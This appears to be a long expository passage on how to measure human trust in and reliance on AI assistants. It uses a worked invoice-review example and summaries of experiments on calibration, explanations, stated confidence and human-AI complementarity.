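
*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises Lee and See's three ways that trust can fit a system. One is calibration, the match between trust and the system's actual capabilities. The invoice manager thinks the agent is right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 80%, so the manager's trust is 15 percentage points too high.

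Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capabilities change. Suppose a software update cuts the agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, and the manager's estimate of it falls from 95% to 90%. Resolution is low because a 20-point drop in accuracy lowered trust by only 5 points. Good calibration without resolution may be luck. If the agent's accuracy was 80%, a manager who guessed 80% before seeing any invoices would look perfectly calibrated. For this reason, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* explains, the research tradition counts trust as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by changing the agent's accuracy, but not by observing a single batch in which it stays at 80%.

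Specificity is how finely trust distinguishes between the different things a system does. Suppose 120 of the 200 invoices are for services and 80 are for delivered goods. The agent never opens the delivery records, so it is right on 114 of the service invoices (95%) but only 46 of the goods invoices (58%). The manager's 95% confidence is right for services but far too high for goods. Telling the manager that the agent's overall accuracy is 80% would improve measured calibration, but the manager would become too wary of service invoices and would still trust goods invoices too much. Telling the manager that the agent doesn't check deliveries would be more useful. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) calls trust in particular cases local and trust in the system as a whole global, and argues that people need global trust too, because they have to rely on it in new situations.

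### Three percentages for one manager

When a study reports trust or confidence as a percentage, the figure may measure a person's confidence in the agent's overall accuracy, in one recommendation, or in their own final decision. These figures can differ widely, even for the same manager reviewing the same invoices.

The manager was 95% confident in 150 final decisions and got 124 of them right, and was 75% confident in the other 50 and got 34 right. Average confidence was therefore 90%, but 158 of the 200 decisions (79%) were right, so the manager was overconfident by 11 percentage points.

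Because the only choices are to pay or to hold, these ratings also show how likely the manager thought each recommendation was to be right. A manager who accepts a recommendation with 95% confidence gives it a 95% chance of being right, and one who rejects it with 75% confidence gives it a 25% chance. If all 20 rejections were among the 50 less confident decisions, the manager gave the recommendations an average chance of 85%.

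| Question | Manager's answer, on average | Truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the agent right? | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| How likely is this recommendation to be right? | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| How likely is your final decision to be right? | 90% | 79% | 11 points |

The 5-point gap looks reassuring, but it averages out mistakes in opposite directions:

| Manager's belief that the recommendation was right | Recommendations | Actually right |
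|---|---|---|
| 95% (accepted) | 150 | 124 (83%) |
| 75% (accepted) | 30 | 25 (83%) |
| 25% (rejected) | 20 | 11 (55%) |

The manager trusted most of the accepted recommendations too much and the rejected ones far too little. The accepted recommendations that the manager doubted were right just as often as the other accepted ones, so these doubts didn't help identify which were wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use a measure that prevents this cancelling out. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the ratings into bins by level of confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its direction, and averages the gaps:

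ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|

For the recommendations, this gives 0.75 × 12.3 + 0.15 × 8.3 + 0.10 × 30, or 13.5 points, compared with a simple gap of 5. For the final decisions it gives 11 points, the same as the simple gap, because the manager was overconfident at both levels. Small bins make the ECE unreliable. With 34 right out of 50, the manager's true accuracy at 75% confidence could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, so the manager may be well calibrated at that level. The overconfidence at 95% is much clearer, because the plausible range there is 77% to 89%.

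Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. A right decision at 95% confidence adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The manager's total is

124 × 0.0025 + 26 × 0.9025 + 34 × 0.0625 + 16 × 0.5625 = 34.9

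which, divided by 200, gives a Brier score of 0.1745. Rating every decision at 50% would score 0.25, so this may seem respectable. But a manager who made the same decisions and gave 79% confidence to all of them would score 0.1659, which is better, despite showing no idea which ones were wrong.

The Brier score is a poor way to compare two managers' calibration, because it also depends on how often they are right. A manager with an easier batch could be just as overconfident and score much better. If the invoice manager had reported 83% confidence on the 150 decisions and 68% on the other 50, matching the actual accuracy in each group, the score would have improved only to about 0.162. More than three-quarters of that 0.162 comes from the 42 wrong decisions.

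The most important ability in review is knowing which cases to doubt, and neither calibration error nor the Brier score isolates it. Steyvers and colleagues measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the manager's AUC is about 0.58 for both the recommendations and the final decisions. The formula Steyvers and colleagues published gives no credit for ties. This makes little difference on a fine confidence scale, but with only two levels it would put the manager's final decisions at 0.30, which looks worse than chance.

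### Longer answers, explanations and sources

People reading an LLM's answer do about as badly as the invented manager at judging whether it is right. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people each rated the chance that an LLM had answered each of 40 questions correctly. They saw the answer and its explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78 across three models, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' ratings. The internal confidence contained usable information about the models' mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

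The researchers then varied the explanations' length and how sure they sounded. People were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after a bare answer such as "I am somewhat sure the answer is B". Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, since the AUC was 0.54 with them and 0.57 with no explanation. An invoice agent that writes three paragraphs to justify each payment could therefore raise a manager's confidence without helping them spot mistakes.

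Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but this result is weaker evidence about ordinary use. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone whose expectations came from easier questions would look overconfident on this set. Newer models are also more accurate. The effect of length is a better guide to ordinary use, because it was measured by comparing different explanations of the same questions.

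Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with low confidence. In these cases, both calibration and AUC improved, but people's own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate because they didn't know enough to do better than the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Doubting the model when it is likely to be wrong helps only if the reviewer can then check the answer or refer it to someone else. The participants could do neither, but an accounts manager can open the delivery record or escalate the invoice.

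Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people do better when they have something to check. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, and showed them a response to each from a fictional LLM called Theta. The responses varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included three links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations.

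| Response contained | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Confidence in own answer when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with its right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones. But sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, even though only 32% of their own answers were right in those cases. Sources therefore improved reliance but moved confidence further from accuracy, and a study that measured only one of these would have missed the other effect.

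The sources had an effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Some participants said that the presence of sources made an answer more credible. A manager may likewise find an agent more credible when it attaches the purchase order and a link to the supplier's file, even without opening either. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

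Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered yes to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, and still did so 69.7% of the time when it was inconsistent.

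Explanations may both reduce and increase over-reliance on AI advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with AI advice, and some also saw explanations of the features behind it. Explanations came with greater transparency, which was directly associated with fewer switches from a right judgment to wrong advice. But greater transparency also went with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold the AI responsible, and these went with more such switches. The researchers randomly assigned explanations but not trust, so the pathway through trust and responsibility is less certain than the effect of explanations on transparency. If that pathway is real, a firm that adds explanations and sees no change in over-reliance can't infer that managers ignored them, because a benefit and a harm may have cancelled out.

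### When the AI states its own confidence

An obvious remedy is for the agent to display how sure it is, but then its stated confidence must also be checked against its actual accuracy. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested the effect of a mismatch between the two. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. Its confidence matched its accuracy on eight puzzles, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. This was reversed on seven puzzles, and the AI expressed medium confidence on the other five.

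Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with fitting labels and by 2 points with misleading ones. The odds ratio for giving up a right answer for wrong advice, one of the dominance measures described earlier, was 0.14 with fitting labels and 0.46 with misleading ones. The odds ratio for keeping a wrong answer despite right advice was 0.54 with fitting labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. So misleading labels did more harm by making people dismiss good advice than by making them accept bad advice.

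Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the AI's confidence label didn't match the correctness of its advice, partly because they rated the AI as slightly more useful when the label fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But someone who simply followed high-confidence advice and ignored the rest would produce the same pattern of decisions. When advice is wrong, a fitting label is low confidence and a misleading one is high confidence, so the comparison shows that people accept wrong advice more readily when it is labelled high-confidence. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as much more useful (2.48) than low-confidence advice (1.87), which also suggests that they were responding to the label.

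The experiment is also an extreme case. A single answer can't really be miscalibrated, because an AI that is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten. But on the eight puzzles with fitting labels, the AI was always right when labeled high-confidence and always wrong when labeled low-confidence, so the label revealed whether its answer was correct. No real agent's confidence scores are that reliable. Everyone also saw the puzzles in the same order, and the puzzles differed between conditions, so difficulty could account for part of the effect.

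The study also offers a way to score agreement, which RAIR and RSR leave out. Fregosi and colleagues asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. Reliance counts as appropriate if confidence rises when the person and the AI were both right from the start, or falls when both were wrong. For the 16 invoices on which the manager and the agent made the same mistake, this would at least show whether the agent's agreement had made the manager more confident in the wrong answer.

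Some researchers argue that stated confidence can help even when it is inaccurate. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that appeared more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, as they often do in laboratory studies. But a manager who already approves nine recommendations in ten doesn't need more encouragement to accept them. A firm should check the agent's confidence scores against audited invoices before showing the scores to the manager, who will probably act on them whether or not they are accurate.

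### Confidence in one's own answer after using AI

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people who use AI often go beyond trusting it and stop reasoning for themselves. They call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

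In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. When people consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give. More than half of answers were wrong without AI. People also chose when to consult the chatbot, perhaps mostly when they were stuck. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. These figures also don't show how carefully people checked the chatbot's answers, since someone can examine a wrong answer and still find it convincing.

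People with access to the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. They were also more accurate on average, because the good advice helped more than the bad advice hurt. If the confidence rating is read as the expected share of right answers, people overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it, so roughly half of the 11.7-point rise in confidence was justified.

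A single overall rating can't show when people were overconfident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for confidence after each puzzle. It averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it wasn't, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 25 points in both cases. When people had the chatbot, their accuracy was 74.4% if it was right and 37.7% if it was wrong, but their confidence didn't differ significantly. They were slightly overconfident when the advice was good and much more overconfident when it was bad. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since each extra 10 points went with 22% higher odds of being right.

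In the third experiment, some participants also received 20 cents for each right answer, entry into a prize draw, and feedback after each puzzle on whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones, so they were better at telling good advice from bad and not just more cautious. Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it can't show which helped. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate overall, but there was no reliable evidence that it changed how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

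### How trust changes from one case to the next

In the first of these experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so it is unclear whether trust led them to follow the chatbot or following it led them to report more trust.

Srinivasan and Thomason addressed the question of order by measuring trust repeatedly. Each participant worked through 30 cases. In each one, they made a decision, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, decided again, and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that rating with their behaviour on the next case. Twenty of the participants were medical doctors, who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. The others had at least an undergraduate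 degree and answered school science questions.

In cases where doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Even doctors with high trust were fairly resistant to wrong diagnoses compared with the invented manager, who accepted the AI's wrong answer in 63% of such cases.

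In the doctors' figures, trust predicts reliance but may not cause it. A doctor who knows little about a disease might both trust the AI more and be less able to spot its mistakes. The sample was also small, with at most about 170 wrong diagnoses to divide between levels of trust. The paper's correlations between trust and switching to the AI's answer, 0.80 to 0.95, look very strong partly because they were calculated from averages for each trust level, which smooths out differences between people and cases.

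Further experiments with randomly assigned groups are better evidence that trust ratings are useful. When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer, and under-reliance fell by 13–31% across the tasks. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why it might be wrong, and over-reliance fell by 10–23%. Showing either kind of explanation all the time generally worked less well. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's interactions with the AI instead of asking, but the estimates weren't accurate enough to tell when trust was high or low. A firm therefore can't expect to infer a manager's trust from the approval log.

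Unlike these participants, an accounts manager usually doesn't learn immediately whether the AI was right. As far as the manager can tell, the 180 accepted recommendations were right and the 20 rejected ones were wrong, so the agent seems to have been right 90% of the time, which is close to the manager's belief that it is 95% accurate. Reviewing another thousand invoices in the same way wouldn't correct that belief, because each wrong recommendation the manager accepts looks like another success.

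Trust can fall suddenly when a mistake comes to light, but not everyone reacts the same way. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from LLMs. Of those who used LLMs, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly, and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some adjusted their trust to the stakes. One participant would trust an answer completely if mistakes didn't matter, but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. The survey relied on people's recollections and recruited partly through a university's own channels, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Even so, the varied reactions make it risky to assume that every manager becomes suspicious after an error.

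Suppose the invoice manager starts the batch with a trust rating of 9 out of 10. After invoice 60, an important supplier complains that the firm is holding a correct invoice, and the manager discovers that the agent recommended the hold. The manager's trust drops to 3. Over the next 40 invoices the manager rejects eight correct recommendations, then gradually regains confidence and finishes at 8. A colleague whose trust stayed at 8 throughout would give the same answer on a final questionnaire. The manager's under-reliance rate for the whole batch, 7%, wouldn't show the temporary loss of trust either.

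*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust as the best outcome of a process in which experience changes trust. To observe that process, a study has to measure trust several times and record when the person learned of each error. The time of discovery matters more than the time of the error, because an undiscovered error can't lower trust.

Asking people about trust repeatedly may make them think harder about it than they otherwise would. Even a single survey can have an effect. Two respondents quoted by Ryser and colleagues seem to have lost trust while filling in the survey, after reading an example of a false answer. Asking the manager after a random tenth of the invoices, rather than after every one, would reduce this interference and still detect a long dip in trust.

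Different measures of trust can also change at different rates. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), one measure came to match the car's performance over time, while another continued to reflect the trust drivers had before the experiment. Similarly, a manager might report less trust in an agent after an error but keep approving its recommendations out of habit. Researchers would need both questionnaire answers and approval records to see that the manager's attitude had changed while their behaviour stayed the same.

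## Decision quality: what the final decisions are compared with

A firm cares about the manager's trust in the agent mainly because that trust affects which invoices get paid. The manager's final decisions were right on 158 of the 200 invoices, or 79%. To judge whether that is a good result, the firm needs to compare it with how often the manager would have been right without the agent, and how often the agent would have been right without the manager.

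### Manager alone, agent alone, both together

| Who decides | Right decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Manager alone (first judgments) | 140 | 70% |
| Agent alone (every recommendation approved unread) | 160 | 80% |
| Manager and agent together | 158 | 79% |
| Best possible choice between the two | 184 | 92% |

The bottom row shows the result if someone always picked the right answer when either the manager or the agent had it. The only wrong decisions would then be on the 16 invoices that both got wrong.

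The manager gets 18 more invoices right with the agent than without it. But the agent alone would have got two more right than the manager and agent together, because the manager corrected nine of its mistakes and changed 11 of its right answers to wrong ones. Researchers call an improvement over the person alone "human augmentation". They use "synergy", or "complementarity", only when the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. A vendor could truthfully advertise a nine-point improvement in the manager's accuracy even though the firm was paying for a review that made the agent's decisions slightly less accurate.

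Many studies don't test the AI working alone, and this can hide the most important result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to an LLM and 74% for those without it. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it, so those with access gained almost nothing from a tool that was better at the task. Without the LLM's own score, the other two would suggest that it had little to offer.

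Final decisions should also be compared with the best possible choice between the manager's answer and the agent's, which shows how much a reviewer could add. For the invoices, perfect choices would improve on the agent in the 24 cases (12%) where the manager's first answer was right and the agent's was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found even less room for improvement. On questions testing knowledge, long-document reading and the detection of deception, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so perfect choices would have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to about 78%. Choosing between the two answers by their stated confidence reached only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. A firm should measure the room for improvement before paying for training or a new interface, because learning when to override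 the agent can't help much if the manager is almost never right when the agent is wrong.

### When mistakes cost different amounts

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a wrongful payment usually costs a firm more than a needless hold. Suppose a wrongful payment costs €4,000 on average and a needless hold €150. The table compares the manager with a more cautious colleague who reviews the same batch, and with the agent acting without review.

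| Who decides | Wrongful payments | Needless holds | Total mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20 | 20 | 40 | €83,000 |
| Manager | 12 | 30 | 42 | €52,500 |
| Cautious colleague | 5 | 45 | 50 | €26,750 |

The ranking by cost is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. All nine mistakes that the manager corrected were wrongful payments, while ten of the 11 correct answers that the manager overturned became needless holds. The review therefore saved the firm €30,500, even though it lowered accuracy.

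The colleague makes seven fewer wrongful payments and 15 more needless holds, and so is cheaper whenever a wrongful payment costs more than 15/7, or about 2.1, times as much as a needless hold. Reporting this break-even ratio is more useful than reporting a single total, because people in the firm may disagree about the exact costs but agree that their ratio is above 2.1.

Assuming a fixed cost per mistake can also lead to absurd advice. Holding all 200 invoices would cost at most 200 × €150, or €30,000, which is less than the manager's mistakes cost. But suppliers would stop delivering to a firm that never paid, so a needless hold costs €150 only while such holds are rare. Researchers who weight mistakes by cost should check whether their weights give plausible totals for someone who approves everything and for someone who approves nothing.

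### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The manager made 26 fewer right decisions than the best possible choice would have produced. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides such a shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

They imagine a perfectly rational chooser who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and follows whichever is more likely to pay off. The framework compares four expected payoffs:

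- R₀, from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better
- R, from the rational chooser's decisions
- Rᵐ, from the rational chooser's decisions if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did
- B, from the real person's decisions

The most that a combination can add is Δ = R − R₀, and the two losses are fractions of it:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

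discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

If each right decision is worth one point, R₀ for the invoices is 160, R is at most 184, and Δ is 24. The manager followed the agent in 48 of the 68 initial disagreements, but the agent was right in only 44. Someone who had to follow the agent 48 times but chose perfectly which times would make four mistakes and score 180. The manager scored 158. The reliance loss is therefore 4/24, or 0.17, and the discrimination loss is (180 − 158)/24, or 0.92. They add up to more than 1 because the manager did worse than the agent alone. Telling the manager to trust the agent a little less could recover at most four decisions. To recover the other 22, the manager would have to judge better which recommendations to doubt.

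Guo and colleagues define "over-reliance" as following the AI more often overall than the rational chooser would. Here the manager followed it in 71% of disagreements instead of 65%, a small excess that reduces the payoff only slightly. The traditional definition gives an over-reliance rate of 78%, which makes excessive trust look like a bigger problem. Guo and colleagues also measure losses in payoffs because some wrong choices hardly matter. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right, it makes no difference on average which one the person follows.

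No manager could be expected to get 184 invoices right (92%), because that would require knowing which answer was right in every disagreement. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of figure as an upper bound and calculate a lower one by grouping similar cases. The agent was right on 114 of the 120 service invoices but only 46 of the 80 goods invoices. Suppose the manager alone was right on 80 of the service invoices and 60 of the goods invoices. Someone who knew only these rates would follow the agent on services and the manager on goods, and would get 174 right, or 87%. That is a more realistic target than 92%, because reaching it doesn't require judging invoices one by one.

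Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational chooser gained very little from the participants' answers, so no explanation or interface could have produced much complementarity. In another, Bansal and colleagues used questions from a law-school admission test. People with AI help did better than either the AI or people alone, but explanations brought no further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI too often but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's answer on.

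### What hundreds of experiments found

The invented manager did better with the agent than alone, but no better than the agent, and experiments usually find the same. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

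The average combines opposite results. People working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the experiments found both patterns with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. In judging hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, which was less than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know more about a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Stubbornness could also explain part of the pattern, because people who usually keep their first answer will perform close to their own level even when the AI is better.

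Combinations of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options, as the manager does (g = −0.27). They seemed to perform better when people created something such as text or images (g = 0.19), but that gain was not significantly different from zero. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

These experiments mostly predate LLMs, and the losses may have shrunk even before LLMs arrived. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results, and they will update the analysis as new experiments appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with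 AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The human checks on the AI agents' work were also small. Still, the two analyses found effects in the same direction using almost entirely separate sets of studies.

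In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That fits the invoice example, where splitting the work by type of invoice beats having the manager review everything. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers treat this result as a hypothesis to test.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame the disappointing averages partly on how researchers run experiments. Only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they had both, it tended to do better (g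 = 0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment had varied feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The finding still matters for the accounts department, because a manager who rarely hears which payments were wrong is working without the feedback that accompanied better results.

### Consultants on a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

Most of these experiments used small, artificial tasks. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who did tasks that senior colleagues had designed to resemble the consultants' usual work. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it.

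About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 smaller tasks, such as dividing up the market and writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do such work well. Graders who didn't know who had used AI rated the answers on a ten-point scale. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview. The consultants with AI also completed 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

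The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The pump invoice is similar, with the delivery record in place of the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. The overview may have lowered accuracy by encouraging people to use the tool more readily, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

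Consultants who used AI also wrote more persuasive recommendations, even when they chose the wrong brand. Graders who had not been told the right answer scored wrong recommendations about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale when the consultant had used AI. A firm that judged its managers by how well they justified their decisions could therefore see its quality ratings rise while accuracy fell. Expert ratings are sometimes the only option when no single answer is right, but they are a poor substitute for a right answer when one exists.

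The 14- to 25-point drop comes from a single task, which the researchers deliberately chose because the April 2023 version of GPT-4 would get it wrong, so it doesn't estimate how much AI harms consultants' work in general. They also didn't test GPT-4 alone, so the experiment can't show whether the consultants improved on its answers. The result is better evidence of what experienced professionals do when a plausible answer is wrong and they have no warning. A more capable model would fail on different tasks, but people would still have to notice when they had reached one.

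### Adviser, coach or delegate

Having a person approve each recommendation is one way to divide the work. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same LLM in a bargaining game. The 243 participants, in groups of three, traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each group played three games, with the LLM in a different role each time. As an adviser, it proposed a move that the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on the move that the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could also choose to act alone on any turn.

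For another game, 44% of participants said they would choose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted no AI. Yet the adviser, the most popular choice, raised groups' scores the least. On a scale where 1 is the largest total gain a group could make, groups without AI had averaged 0.54 in an earlier experiment, and simulated groups made up entirely of AI agents 0.60. Access to the adviser raised the human average by less than 0.01, the coach by 0.03, and the delegate by 0.08, to about 0.62. Even the delegate's increase is only suggestive, because its p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help.

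Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the adviser's offers before submitting them, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it, and they revised their own offers only 31% of the time after the coach's feedback. But the filter doesn't fully explain the results. Accepted trades that began with the adviser's help created almost as much value (3.20 points) as those made by the delegate (3.29). The larger gap was in the trades players proposed without AI, which were worth 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. The delegate's bold offers may have encouraged everyone to trade more, or better bargainers may have been more likely to play alone when using the AI meant giving up control. The LLM also took over ten seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its advice or feedback.

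A chip game shows why a firm shouldn't choose a procedure by asking managers which one they like, because people like being able to change a recommendation whether or not their changes improve it. The game isn't enough reason for a firm to stop reviewing payments, though, because its players have no suppliers to lose and no auditor to answer to.

### When it is right to accept almost everything

If the agent is more accurate than the manager, the firm might reasonably tell the manager to approve nearly every recommendation. When the only choices are to pay or to hold, either the agent or the manager must be right whenever they disagree, and the more accurate one must be right more often. The agent was right in 44 of the 68 disagreements and the manager in 24. The difference of 20 equals the agent's 160 right answers minus the manager's 140, and it would be the same however much their mistakes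 overlapped.

But the firm has to know that the agent is more accurate, and a small audit may not establish this. In an audit of 200 invoices, the agent's lead is 10 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 18. With 50 invoices and the same rates, the range would be −6 to 26, so the manager could still be more accurate. The lead can also disappear after a software update or a change of suppliers.

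The argument for approving everything also assumes that nothing the manager can see helps predict the agent's mistakes. In this example something does, because 34 of the 40 mistakes concern goods, where the manager is more accurate than the agent. Accepting every recommendation gives 160 right decisions, while accepting those on services and relying on the manager for goods gives 174. The agent's higher overall accuracy is a reason to defer to it only when the manager can't tell where it is strong and where it is weak.

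Shared mistakes are a different problem because they make agreement between the manager and the agent less reassuring. If their mistakes were independent, they would be right about 90% of the times they agreed. If the manager also made every one of the agent's 40 mistakes, that figure would fall to 78%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who overlook this and treat an AI's advice as independent evidence even when both have drawn on the same facts, so they count those facts twice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes these people's decisions worse than no AI would, and a strong enough AI does better alone than with them. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse for having the advice. The model therefore supports leaving people out only while they combine evidence badly, and it doesn't imply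 that they know nothing useful.

The case for deference is weaker still when errors have unequal costs. The manager's review lowered accuracy slightly but saved €30,500, because the payments it prevented would have cost more than the delays it caused. Approving a "hold" recommendation without checking risks €150, while approving a "pay" recommendation risks €4,000. The firm could sensibly let the manager accept nearly all the holds and still require checks before large payments.

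The manager may have little reason to make those checks. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides how much effort to put into verifying an AI's output. The value of checking with effort s is

(1 − pₐ) × φ(s) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] − C_v(s)

where pₐ is the probability that the AI is right, φ(s) the probability that the check finds an existing mistake, b the benefit of a right result, ℓ the loss from a wrong one, p_w the probability that the worker then gets it right, C_w the cost of redoing the work, and C_v(s) the cost of the check.

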